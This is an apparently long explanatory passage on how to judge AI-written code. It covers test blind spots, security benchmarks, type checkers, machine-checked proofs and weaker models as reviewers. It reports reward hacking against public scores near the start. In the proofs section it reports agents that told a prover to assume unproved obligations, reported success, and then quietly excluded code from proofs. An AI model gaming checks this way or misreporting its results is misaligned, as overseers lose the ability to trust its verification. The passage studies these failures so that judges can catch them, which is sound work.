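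Someone should still check how the code passes the tests. Zhao and colleagues cite the EvilGenie study, in which model judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did. Asking the agent to examine its own work is less reliable. In earlier experiments, Zhao and colleagues had agents improve programs against a public score and checked whether a private score improved too. When the agents reviewed their work for signs of gaming after each significant gain, the share of runs that improved only the public score fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on one benchmark but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

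## Defects that test runs do not reach

A coder cannot fit code to held-out tests, but code that passes them can still contain defects. Each run tries one input in one environment with one order of events, and the tester checks only some of the run's effects. Better tests would catch some of the missed defects, but no finite set of runs can rule out the rest.

| Why runs miss the defect | Example | Best available check | What runs can settle |
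|---|---|---|---|
| The input is too rare or too large | A search fails on a list of more than a billion numbers | Tests of extreme values | They can expose the fault, but they rule out others only by covering every input |
| The failure depends on timing | Two deposits arrive together and one disappears | A tool that controls the order of steps | Every order, if the program is small and the input fixed |
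| The failure needs conditions that arise only after release | A program stops working on 29 February | Simulated conditions, then a gradual release | Only the conditions that the tester thinks to simulate |
| The code allows something that must never happen | An uploaded file creates other files on the server | Replayed attacks and a hostile review | Known attacks, but not new ones |
| The defect lies outside the program's behaviour | The code is hard to change | Review by the people who will maintain it | Nothing, because the results are correct |

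### Inputs that are too rare or too large

Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes a mistake in the version he wrote for Java's standard library. It is in the line that calculates the middle position:

```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

A Java `int` cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. Suppose a binary search is looking for a number near the end of a sorted list of 1.5 billion elements. It first checks position 749,999,999 and discards the lower half, so `low` is now 750,000,000 and `high` is 1,499,999,999. Their sum, 2,249,999,999, is too large for an `int`, so Java calculates a middle position of −1,022,483,648. The program stops with an error because no such position exists.

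The mistake went unnoticed for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program. The version in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* had the same mistake for two decades, although Bentley had both tested it and proved it correct. In his proof, he assumed that the line computes the average of the two positions, which is true for ordinary whole numbers but not always for `int` values.

The failure needs a list of more than about a billion elements, which would take up at least 4 GB as `int` values. But a tester doesn't need such a list to expose it. It is enough to move the calculation into its own function and call it with large positions:

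```java
static int middle(int low, int high) { return (low + high) / 2; }

middle(1_500_000_000, 1_500_000_000)   // returns -647483648
```

The expression `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids the overflow. The C and C++ standards did not guarantee that Bloch's first fix for those languages would work, and he corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

Testing extreme values works when the tester can guess which inputs will cause errors. But an author can also write code that produces errors only on a rare trigger, like the 21 contest submissions that Sinha and colleagues removed from REFUTE.

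### Failures that depend on timing

A *thread* is a sequence of steps that runs alongside others in the same program. Suppose two threads, A and B, each deposit $10 in an account that holds $100, using this function:

```python
def deposit(amount):
    global balance
    current = balance             # read
    balance = current + amount    # write
```

The final balance should be $120. Each thread reads and then writes, and the steps of the two threads can mix in six ways, called *interleavings*:

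| Order of steps | Final balance |
|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | $120 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | $120 |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | $110 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | $110 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | $110 |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | $110 |

Suppose two threads each add a deposit to the same account by reading the balance and then writing the new total. If both read before either writes, one deposit is lost. This happens in four of the six possible orders of these reads and writes. A tester would soon notice the bug if all six were equally likely, but a thread usually runs for a long stretch without interruption, so the two correct orders occur nearly every time. The code can therefore pass a test a million times and still lose a customer's deposit on the same input.

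The number of orders also grows quickly. Two threads of n steps each can interleave in

(2n)! / (n!)²

ways. That is 6 for two steps each, 184,756 for ten, and about 138 billion for twenty. Repeating an ordinary test is a poor way to cover them, because the tester has no control over which order comes up.

*Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* (Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2008) presented Chess, a tool that controls the order in which threads' steps run and makes each test run follow a different order. It starts with the orders that interrupt a thread least often, since many timing bugs need only a few interruptions. For example, one interruption is enough to lose a deposit if thread A reads the balance, thread B reads and writes it, and then A writes. For two threads of twenty steps each, only 40 of the 138 billion possible orders contain at most one interruption.

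The researchers tried Chess on a software library whose nightly tests repeated each case hundreds to millions of times. After many months without trouble, one test had failed to finish. Chess found the cause in just over twenty seconds, on the 6,737th interleaving. If one thread cancelled a set of tasks while another was collecting them, both could process the same task, causing a *deadlock*, in which threads wait for each other forever. Chess could then replay that interleaving, giving a judge a failure that anyone can reproduce.

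*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used a similar search to judge Java programs from 23 language models. The tool, Java Pathfinder, explores the possible orders in which threads can run, within limits on time and on the length of each run. The best model, GPT-5, solved 77% of 115 problems at the first attempt, though newer models may do better. The tool found deadlocks in two of GPT-5's programs and *race conditions*, in which threads use shared data without coordinating, in six.

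These verdicts can be wrong in either direction. Of the 37 programs by Claude Opus 4.1 that failed, 15 failed because the tool or its environment stopped early, so some of those 15 may have been correct. Huang and colleagues read 115 of the programs that had passed and found nine that were wrong, including some that passed the wrong variables between threads. The tool checks for deadlocks, races and crashes but does not compare the program's results with the specification, so the judge still needs ordinary tests.

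For a small program and a fixed input, such a tool can try every order and rule out a timing failure on that input. Larger programs have too many orders to try. A programmer can reduce the number with a *lock*, which allows only one thread at a time to run a piece of code. If `deposit` uses a lock, only the two correct orders remain, but a reviewer still has to check that every piece of code that changes the balance uses the same lock. Another option is a proof. *Mizzle* (2026) examines whether a model can prove that a short program contains a race without seeing a test that exposes it.

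The same loss can occur when two servers update one database. Network delays then affect the order of operations, so a tool that controls only the threads on one machine cannot explore every possible order.

### Conditions that arise only after release

Some inputs never appear in a function's list of arguments. This function is meant to return the date on which a one-year subscription ends:

```python
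from datetime import date

def expiry_date():
    today = date.today()
    return today.replace(year=today.year + 1)
```

Suppose a function adds one to the current year to calculate when a one-year subscription ends. It works every day until 29 February 2028, when it stops with an error because 2029 has no such date. Repeating a test that uses the current date would not reveal the problem before then. A better test would use 29 February as the current date, which is easier if the function takes the date as an argument. The specification also has to define whether a subscription starting that day ends on 28 February or 1 March.

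The clock is only one of these hidden inputs. Musuvathi and colleagues distinguish the timing of threads from values that the environment supplies, such as the initial contents of memory or an operating system error when a program tries to read a file. They note that most test systems clean up the memory, disk and network between runs. This makes failures easier to reproduce, but it also removes the conditions that cause some failures, such as a disk that fills up after three weeks of use.

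Testers can simulate a full disk, a slow network or a service that returns an error. They should also test the version that users will receive, since one of the regressions in the Bun port appeared only in release builds. Simulations cover only the conditions that somebody thought of, so they cannot rule out failures in unforeseen combinations of hardware, data and other software. After these tests, the best check is a gradual release, in which a small share of users get the new version first and the developers can quickly restore the old one.

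### Things that must never happen

Ordinary tests check that a program does something useful for a legitimate user, so they can miss security flaws, which let an attacker make the program do things it must never do. For example, a program that imports documents may handle every normal file correctly and still let a specially made one overwrite files elsewhere on the computer.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, scored the same AI-written code for functionality and security. They made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities: filling in the function that had contained the vulnerability, writing the whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The specifications described what the software should do without mentioning security. Hidden functional tests then checked whether the code worked, and hidden security tests attacked the running program.

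The researchers ran the functional tests and the security tests on two versions of the code. The original vulnerable code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired code had to pass both. They also pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which have no effect when the program runs. If this version passed the security tests, the tests were checking the text of the code instead of its behaviour, and the researchers dropped the task.

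Each of six models attempted all 450 tasks once:

| Model | Passed functional tests | Passed functional and security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% |

Even for the two best models, more than 70% of working programs failed the security tests. Kimi K3 had the highest functional score and the lowest security score.

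In one attempt, Kimi K3 was asked to write a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote its own tests, found that its code reported success on a corrupt archive, fixed this, and finished with 33 passing checks. The code then passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It read the settings with a library's default loader, which lets the uploaded file create any kind of object on the server, including ones that write files. None of Kimi K3's 33 checks used a malicious archive. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed both sets of hidden tests.

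These rates do not apply to ordinary code, because every task concerns a place where developers had already made a security mistake, and the researchers favoured large projects and complicated repairs. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, and Qwen3.8-Max helped to write the tests and specifications, although it finished in the middle of the ranking. The security scores may also be too high. Tasks have an average of only 6.8 security tests each, built around one known weakness, so a program that passes them may have others.

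The code in the archive example can reasonably be called defective even though its specification does not mention security, because hardly any user would want an uploaded file to be able to create arbitrary objects on the server. It is harder to call code defective when security depends on a policy that nobody stated. In one task, a function had to fetch files from addresses that users supplied. The official repair allows it to read local files only from one particular folder, but the specification does not mention this restriction, and none of the six models added it. Across all the models, code was both functional and secure in 34% of attempts at tasks about memory errors, which can usually be fixed by adding a check to the code itself. The figure was below 1% for tasks about revealing information, where the programmer must know which data are private.

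Asking for secure code helps, but not enough. Adding one sentence that asked for it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of functional and secure solutions from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its functional score fell by only 1.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate rose by only about one point. A more useful specification would state a specific policy, such as "the service must never read files outside this folder", because a critic can then try to violate it and a judge can rule on the result.

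Earlier benchmarks found a similar gap between working code and secure code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 186 tasks from Python projects. The agent with the highest functional score, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%, even with a general reminder about security. On C and C++ tasks about memory errors, the best agent in *SecureVibeBench* (2025) produced correct and secure code 23.8% of the time.

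Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe a mistake that would escape any test that checks only the program's output. An agent had to write the function Django uses to check passwords. Its version rejects a login immediately if the account exists but has no usable password, whereas Django takes measurably longer to reject a username that doesn't exist. Both rejections are correct, but an attacker can time them to learn which usernames exist. To catch this, a test has to compare the times of two runs, much as a metamorphic test compares their results.

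Once a weakness is known, a test can replay the attack against every new version. Passing tests can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried, so the best available checks for unknown weaknesses are a fuzzer and a reviewer who thinks like an attacker. The reviewer could be a different model, since the models in Wu and colleagues' experiment often avoided different mistakes. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six models produced a secure solution, while the best single model did so for 25.1%. The experiment did not test whether one model would catch another's mistakes in review.

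### Code that is hard to maintain

Suppose two programs return the same correct result for every input, but one stores a tax rate in a single place and the other repeats it in five files. No test of the results can distinguish them, yet when the rate changes, a programmer has to find all five copies in the second program. Automatic tools can catch some of these problems by checking the text of the code for repetition or inconsistent style. A project's *maintainers*, the developers who decide which changes to accept, judge whether the code suits that project.

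In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers would accept code that had passed its tests. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, which are all projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

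The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted. This time they accepted only 68%, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score was 34 / 68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's test score, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. The adjusted gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. This range may partly reflect the standards of individual maintainers, since only one person reviewed the pytest patches.

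The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The gap therefore does not measure maintainability alone, since a better test could have caught many of the patches that did not work or broke something else. METR shows the proportions only in a chart, but The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The reasons also varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failing the tests to poor quality alone, and GPT-5 had more trouble with quality than the Claude models.

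METR's main caveat is that each agent submitted one patch and got no feedback or chance to revise it, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from the maintainers and submits an improved version. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems. It also warns against using the results to compare people with AI, because they worked under different conditions.

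The review also differed from normal practice in other ways. The maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. They also ignored whether a patch included its own tests, which favoured the agents. The rate of improvement was 9.6 points a year lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests, but METR treats this as weak evidence because the result depends on the choice of models.

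METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. The audits of SWE-bench Verified cast doubt on this, because they found that some of its tests reject correct code. METR checked 31 failed patches for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task, and correcting for this hardly changed the result. But METR had not chosen those patches at random, so the check may have missed other unfair tests.

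Even a maintainer who approves code is only predicting that it will be easy to work with. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) therefore studies what happens to agents' contributions after projects accept them, which benchmarks do not record.

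## What type checks and proofs settle

A test run shows what a program does on one input. Type checkers and proof checkers analyze the program's text, so their results can cover every input. They may establish very little about the program's behavior on those inputs, everything the specification requires, or something in between.

### How a type checker reaches a verdict

Gao, Bird and Barr, in *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), give a small example in JavaScript, a language in which programmers do not declare types:

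```javascript
function addNumbers(x, y) {
  return x + y;
}
console.log(addNumbers(3, "0"));
```

The second argument is the text "0", not the number 0. JavaScript turns the 3 into text, joins the two and prints `30`. In TypeScript, Microsoft's extension of JavaScript, the programmer can declare that both arguments must be numbers by changing the first line to `function addNumbers(x: number, y: number) {`.

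Inside the function, the checker treats `x` and `y` as unknown numbers and infers that `x + y` is also a number. At the call, it compares each argument with its declared type and reports an error because `"0"` is text. Its result for the function holds for all numbers because it doesn't depend on specific values.

But passing the type check establishes little about the result. A version with `x - y` would also pass, as the faulty `largest` did, because it returns a number. Type systems such as Rust's establish more, but even they do not normally express a requirement such as "the result is the largest element of the list".

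A type error is not yet a counterexample, because the checker also rejects some programs that work. This line copies a list by adding its elements one at a time to an empty list:

```typescript
const copy = [3, 1, 2].reduce((acc, x) => { acc.push(x); return acc; }, []);
```

The code correctly produces `[3, 1, 2]` when run as JavaScript. TypeScript rejects it under strict settings because the type checker treats the empty list at the end as one that can never hold elements. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case and calls it a well-known limitation of the compiler.

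In another of their examples, a function looks for the largest divisor of n by counting down from n − 1. It has no `return` after the loop, so for a negative n it returns nothing. The checker correctly flags this possibility, but the error refutes the candidate only if the specification allows negative numbers. A judge can use a type error as a clue and look for an allowed input on which the flagged line causes a wrong result. In a language such as Rust, a program with type errors doesn't compile, so the candidate fails because it can't be run.

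### How much type checks catch

Gao and colleagues measured how many real bugs a type checker would have caught. They drew 400 fixed bugs at random from public JavaScript projects and restored the code from just before each fix. They added type declarations by hand around the mistake and ran two checkers, TypeScript and Facebook's Flow. The declarations also had to fit the correct program, since a false declaration could make almost any line fail the check.

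Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, and together they caught 63. In most of the bugs they missed, the code didn't do what the specification required. Another common kind was a mistake inside text, such as a wrong web address. A checker can confirm that the address is text, but not that it is the right address.

The 15% figure probably understates how much types help programmers, because these bugs had already reached a shared project, often after testing and review. A type checker would have caught other bugs before the programmer shared the code. The figure also depends on the checker. TypeScript 2.0, which introduced tracking of missing values, caught 22 more of the bugs than version 1.8.

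Language models make type errors too, and Mündler and colleagues found a way to prevent most of them while the model writes code. Before accepting each token, the small piece of code a model adds at each step, their system checks whether the unfinished program could still become one that passes the type checker. If not, the system rules out that token and draws another. In one case, a model had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. The system rejected `, 10)` and accepted `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

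The researchers tried this on six open models with TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, 75% fewer failed to compile on HumanEval and 56% fewer on MBPP. The share that passed the tests rose by an average of only 3.5% relative to its previous value.

The gain varied because some models' programs had mistakes besides the compile errors. Qwen2.5 32B and the weaker CodeLlama 34B each made 636 attempts at the HumanEval tasks. For Qwen2.5 32B, the method removed 15 of 17 compile errors and about 14 more programs passed the tests, so these programs had evidently been correct otherwise. For CodeLlama 34B, it removed 58 of 86 compile errors but only about 15 more programs passed, so most of the repaired programs contained other mistakes.

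All six models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer type errors on such short tasks. The method also took 39–52% longer on average. Once a system lets a model write only well-typed code, passing the type check is no longer evidence that one program is better than another.

### What a machine-checked proof contains

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into an implementation, a specification and a proof. The Dafny version of `largest` in the first section has all three. Its specification consists of a `requires` line, which is a *precondition* on the input, and `ensures` lines, which are *postconditions* on the result. The `invariant` lines belong to the proof and have no effect when the program runs.

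Dafny turns such a program into a list of statements to prove, called *proof obligations*. For a loop, these include the steps of the induction shown for `largest`. Dafny must also prove that the loop ends and that the program never reads past the end of the list. For each obligation, a solver looks for values that would make the statement false. If it proves that none exist, the obligation holds for every input. Verus does much the same for Rust programs. In Lean, a language used for both programs and mathematics, the author supplies more of the argument, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step.

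The judge can accept a checked proof without trusting whoever wrote it. If a model guesses an invariant and the checker accepts it, the proof is as valid as one written by an expert. The critic also does not have to search for a failing input, because the proposer has to show that none exists.

But the proposer can still cheat by changing what the checker has to prove. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software in SPARK, a version of the language Ada with its own proof tool. When an agent could not prove some of the obligations for an early program, it told the tool to assume they were true and reported success. Philipp then instructed it not to do this, and it began excluding parts of the code from the proof instead. An automatic ban on exclusions would not have worked, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections,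 has to stay outside the proof.

The judge should therefore fix the specification before the proposer starts and check that nobody has altered it. The judge should also search for commands that skip or assume part of a proof, such as `assume` in Dafny and `sorry` in Lean. Any part that remains unproved needs a reason that a person has read.

### A specification that an empty list satisfies

Suppose that a user asks for a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, and somebody writes this specification and program:

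```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
{
  ys := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires only that the output be in order. An empty list satisfies it, as it satisfied the same rule in a test, so Dafny accepts a correct proof about a program that discards the user's data.

One more line adds the missing requirement, that the output rearranges the input:

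```dafny
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

A *multiset* records which elements a list contains and how many times each occurs. For `[3, 1, 3]`, the output must contain one 1 and two 3s, and `[1, 3, 3]` is the only ordered list that does. Weaker conditions would allow wrong outputs. If the specification only required the output to have the same length, the program could return `[0, 0, 0]`. If it only required the same numbers, regardless of how often each occurs, the program could return `[1, 3]`.

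Even the complete version doesn't cover speed. A program could try every order of the list until it found a sorted one, and somebody could still prove it correct. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orders, so the program would be useless. *P³* (2026), which studies how models plan programs and proofs together, notes that agents sometimes satisfy benchmark specifications with such impractical programs.

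### What a failed proof may mean

When a checker rejects a proof, the code may still be correct. The Dafny program for `largest` can fail for three quite different reasons.

The code may be wrong, as it is when the program starts with `best := 0`.

The invariant may be too weak. Suppose the programmer leaves out the line `invariant best in xs` but changes nothing else. The code still returns the right answer every time. However, after the loop, Dafny can use only the invariants to prove anything about `best`. The remaining invariants guarantee only that no element exceeds `best`, which would also be true if the list were `[3]` and `best` were 7. Dafny rejects the proof because the invariants don't rule out such a case, even though the code can never produce it.

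The solver may also have failed on a true statement because the statement was too hard or took longer than the time limit allowed. Philipp's agents encountered two such statements, one about rearranging an 8-by-8 grid of bits in an encryption program. The agents eventually proved both by writing out the steps for a different proof checker, Isabelle.

The judge can tell these cases apart by running the program on the values for which the proof failed, which verification tools often report. If the result is wrong, the judge has an ordinary counterexample. If the result is right, as it is for `largest` on `[3]`, the invariant probably needs strengthening. A failed proof without a failing input does not show that the program is wrong.

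### How often models write verified code

Success rates depend heavily on who wrote the specification. In the *vericoding* benchmark, the model receives a formal specification and must write both the program and the proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models five attempts on most tasks and showed them the checker's error messages after each failure. The headline success rates of 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single model solved considerably fewer.

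Two other benchmarks, *VERINA* (2025) and *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also test whether a model can write the specification. *CLEVER* contains 161 tasks described in English. For each task, the model must first write a formal specification in Lean and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference written by a person. It must then write a program and prove that the program satisfies the reference. At first, the best methods completed both stages for only one task.

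*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with three newer agents and raised the best score to 59 tasks. It also found mistakes in the reference specifications of 80 tasks, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. The table therefore also gives results for the sound tasks. It includes *Vero* (2026), which uses whole projects, and results for contest problems from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026).

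| Benchmark | Language | Specification | Best model or system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, 2025 | Dafny | Given | 67.5% |
| Vericoding, 2025 | Rust with Verus | Given | 30.9% |
| Vericoding, 2025 | Lean | Given | 17.9% |
| CLEVER, 78 sound tasks, 2026 | Lean | Given | 92.3% |
| Vero, 43 projects, 2026 | Lean | Given | 62.8% |
| CLEVER, 157 feasible tasks, 2026 | Lean | The model's own, judged valid | 96.2% |
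| CLEVER, all 161 tasks, 2026 | Lean | The model's own, proved equivalent to the reference | 36.6% |
| VeriContest, 687 contest problems, 2026 | Rust | The model's own | 7.8% |

The rows use different tasks, so the gap between 17.9% and 92.3% in Lean does not measure a year's progress. DafnyBench offers a fairer comparison. It provides the program, and the model only has to supply the missing parts of the proof. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best score there rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. In 2026, *AxDafny*, by Breen, Letson and colleagues, presented a system that reached 92.7%.

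Whole projects remain harder than single functions. Every system failed on the same ten of the 43 projects in *Vero*, which the paper attributes to difficulty organizing a large proof rather than a lack of skill at individual steps.

The 96.2% rate needs the most caution because it counts any specification that is a reasonable reading of the description, and the agents themselves judged which ones were. The researchers inspected the best agent's judgements and found them reliable, but no outside reviewer checked them. The stricter rate of 36.6% is too low because it requires equivalence to the reference specifications. Half of those were wrong, and a correct specification cannot be equivalent to a wrong one.

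A model that writes its own specification can also choose one that asks for almost nothing. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method that writes programs in Dafny before translating them into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. Dafny had checked such things as whether the programs always finish, but not whether they did the task. The model was following its instructions, which contained an example without a postcondition, so the fault lies in using "accepted by Dafny" as a measure of correctness. (The paper emphasizes a lower figure of 1.9%, for programs whose postcondition refers to a separately defined specification. That excludes some perfectly good postconditions, so the 94.7% is better evidence.)

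The same researchers built their own system, which requires a postcondition that refers to the specification. Even then, 11.5% of the verified programs for one set of Rust tasks failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% of those for the contest problems. Faulty tests may account for some of these failures, but a likely cause is a specification that did not match the task's requirements.

Specifications written by other people can also be weak. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

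### Where verified software still failed

Every proof assumes, without proving, that the specification is right, that code outside the proof behaves as expected, and that the checker works. Verified software has failed because of false assumptions of each kind.

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing a file of less than 1 GB restores the original. By itself, this theorem has the weakness of any round-trip property, but the agents also proved facts about the compression method. The 2026 essay *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which another AI agent received the code without the proofs and used fuzzers to search for failures. In 105 million runs, the search found no memory errors in the compression code.

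It did find two bugs elsewhere. The part that reads ZIP archives had no proofs, and a 156-byte file with a stated size of exabytes could make the program run out of memory when it tried to allocate that much space.

The other bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that supports every Lean program while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23, much like the sum in Bloch's binary search. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and may write far past the end of them. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

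The same pattern appeared in an older test of the C compiler CompCert. Csmith, which generates random C programs, found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimizer but, according to the essay, did find bugs in the unverified part that reads source code. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems and traced them to false assumptions, mostly about the interfaces between verified and unverified code (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017).

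Philipp's security software failed because of gaps in its specifications. The proof tool had proved all 49,280 obligations, but for most of the programs these showed only that the code would not crash or read outside its memory. In a program for SSH, a system for logging in to other computers, the agent swapped two values in the formula that produces the encryption keys. The connection opened normally, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The proofs could not have caught the mistake because nobody had written the formula into the specification.

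In another program, the code that encodes a message was correct for the smallest version of an encryption scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Only the official test cases for the larger versions exposed the error.

These failures are a reason to use tests alongside proofs. Proofs also take much less time to produce than they used to. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents on that encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. That is a single comparison, and the proof showed only that the program was free of run-time errors.

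The checker can be wrong too, although this is rarer. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean versions up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus short proof of the theorem appear to be checked. An earlier bug affected published results. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that Lean versions before 4.20.0 could report success without properly checking a proof, and that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this.

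The same paper warns about `native_decide`, a Lean command that speeds up some proofs by running compiled code. Anyone who accepts such a proof has to trust the whole compiler as well as the small kernel, and known compiler bugs have allowed people to "prove" false statements. The paper recommends using a patched version of Lean, listing everything the proof assumes, and running a separate checker that forbids such commands.

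Finally, a verified program can still misreport its verdict. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote verified programs that check the answers of other software. One program passed its proof and all its own checks, but the code that reported the result could print the wrong verdict. It took independent review and further testing to expose this and similar faults.

A judge who accepts a proof should record which parts of the program it covers and what it assumes. The judge can then focus tests on the rest, especially the code that reads external input or reports results.

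### Running tests against a specification

A judge can test a specification before anyone tries to prove a program correct. The idea is to turn the postcondition into a small program that receives an input and an output and says whether the output is acceptable. The judge then tries it on outputs already known to be right or wrong. The table does this for three possible specifications of sorting, using the input `[3, 1, 3]`:

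| Output | Correct? | In order | In order, same numbers appear | In order, same numbers equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 3, 3]` | Yes | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| `[]` | No | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| `[1, 3]` | No | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| `[3, 1, 3]` | No | rejected | rejected | rejected |

If a specification accepts a wrong output, it is too weak, and a proof that relies on it may be worthless. The first specification wrongly accepts the empty list, and the second wrongly accepts `[1, 3]`. A good way to produce wrong outputs for testing a specification is to alter a correct one, for instance by removing, repeating or changing an element.

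A specification can also be too strong. If it required each number to be *smaller* than the next, it would reject `[1, 3, 3]`, and no program could satisfy it on this input. Testing the specification only on wrong outputs would not reveal this problem, because a specification that rejects everything also rejects wrong outputs.

Sosso and colleagues found many faults of this kind in CLEVER. In 15 tasks, the author wrote "P and Q" but meant "if P, then Q". For `largest`, the intended rule might be "if the list is not empty, the result is in the list". With "and", the rule becomes "the list is not empty and the result is in the list", which is false for an empty list whatever the program returns. One test with an empty list and any acceptable result would expose the mistake.

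VeriContest, the benchmark of contest problems in the table of success rates, includes such a check. Vempaty and colleagues illustrate it with a specification for the largest number in a list that requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this specification, so its proof succeeds. But if the judge runs the specification on the list `[5, 3, 7]` with the wrong answer 0, the specification accepts the answer, which reveals the flaw.

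These tests catch only the faults that their examples trigger. An earlier study ran automatic tests on CLEVER's specifications and flagged 18 of the 161 tasks, while the later audit flagged 80. Attempts to prove programs correct against the references exposed only about half of the faulty references. Claude completed proofs for 34 tasks whose reference was wrong, usually because the mistake had made the specification easier to satisfy.

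Comparing the reference with a second specification exposed most of the faults. A model wrote the second specification from the English description, without seeing the reference. When the model could not prove the two equivalent, it looked for the reason and often found a mistake in the reference. This is differential testing applied to specifications and, as in other differential testing, a disagreement does not show which side is wrong. In 13 of the tasks, neither specification was wrong, because the English description had more than one reasonable reading and each specification had captured a different one.

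## Disputes that reach a judge without a decisive test

When there is no trusted test, reference implementation or proof, the judge has only the specification, the code, and the arguments of the proposer and the critic. The judge may also be a weaker programmer than either of them. To measure how well such judges do, researchers choose tasks that have tests, hide the tests from the proposer, critic and judge, and run them afterwards to see which verdicts were right.

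### Judging code by reading it

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied how well weaker models review coding agents' work. Their main collection contains 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 at SWE-bench tasks. Of these, 101 failed the benchmark's tests, usually because the patch left out something it needed. The agent had only twelve turns per task, so this failure rate doesn't reflect its normal performance. Six reviewer models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1, could accept a patch, reject it or answer "uncertain".

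One patch shows why omissions are hard to see. A Django search option called `isnull` should accept only the values True and False. The agent added a check that raises an error if the value is `not in (True, False)`. This looks right, but Python treats the integer 1 as equal to True:

```python
1 in (True, False)     # True, so the patch lets 1 through
isinstance(1, bool)    # False, so checking the type would have stopped it
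```

Llama-3.1-8B reviewed the patch five times and accepted it every time. The agent had written a test with the integer 1 that would have exposed the mistake, but its attempts to run the test failed for technical reasons, and it submitted the patch anyway.

In a set of 32 Django tasks, Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine patches with omissions when given only the patch, and GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects. Even with the full record of the agent's work, Qwen-2.5-32B caught only 17% of omissions.

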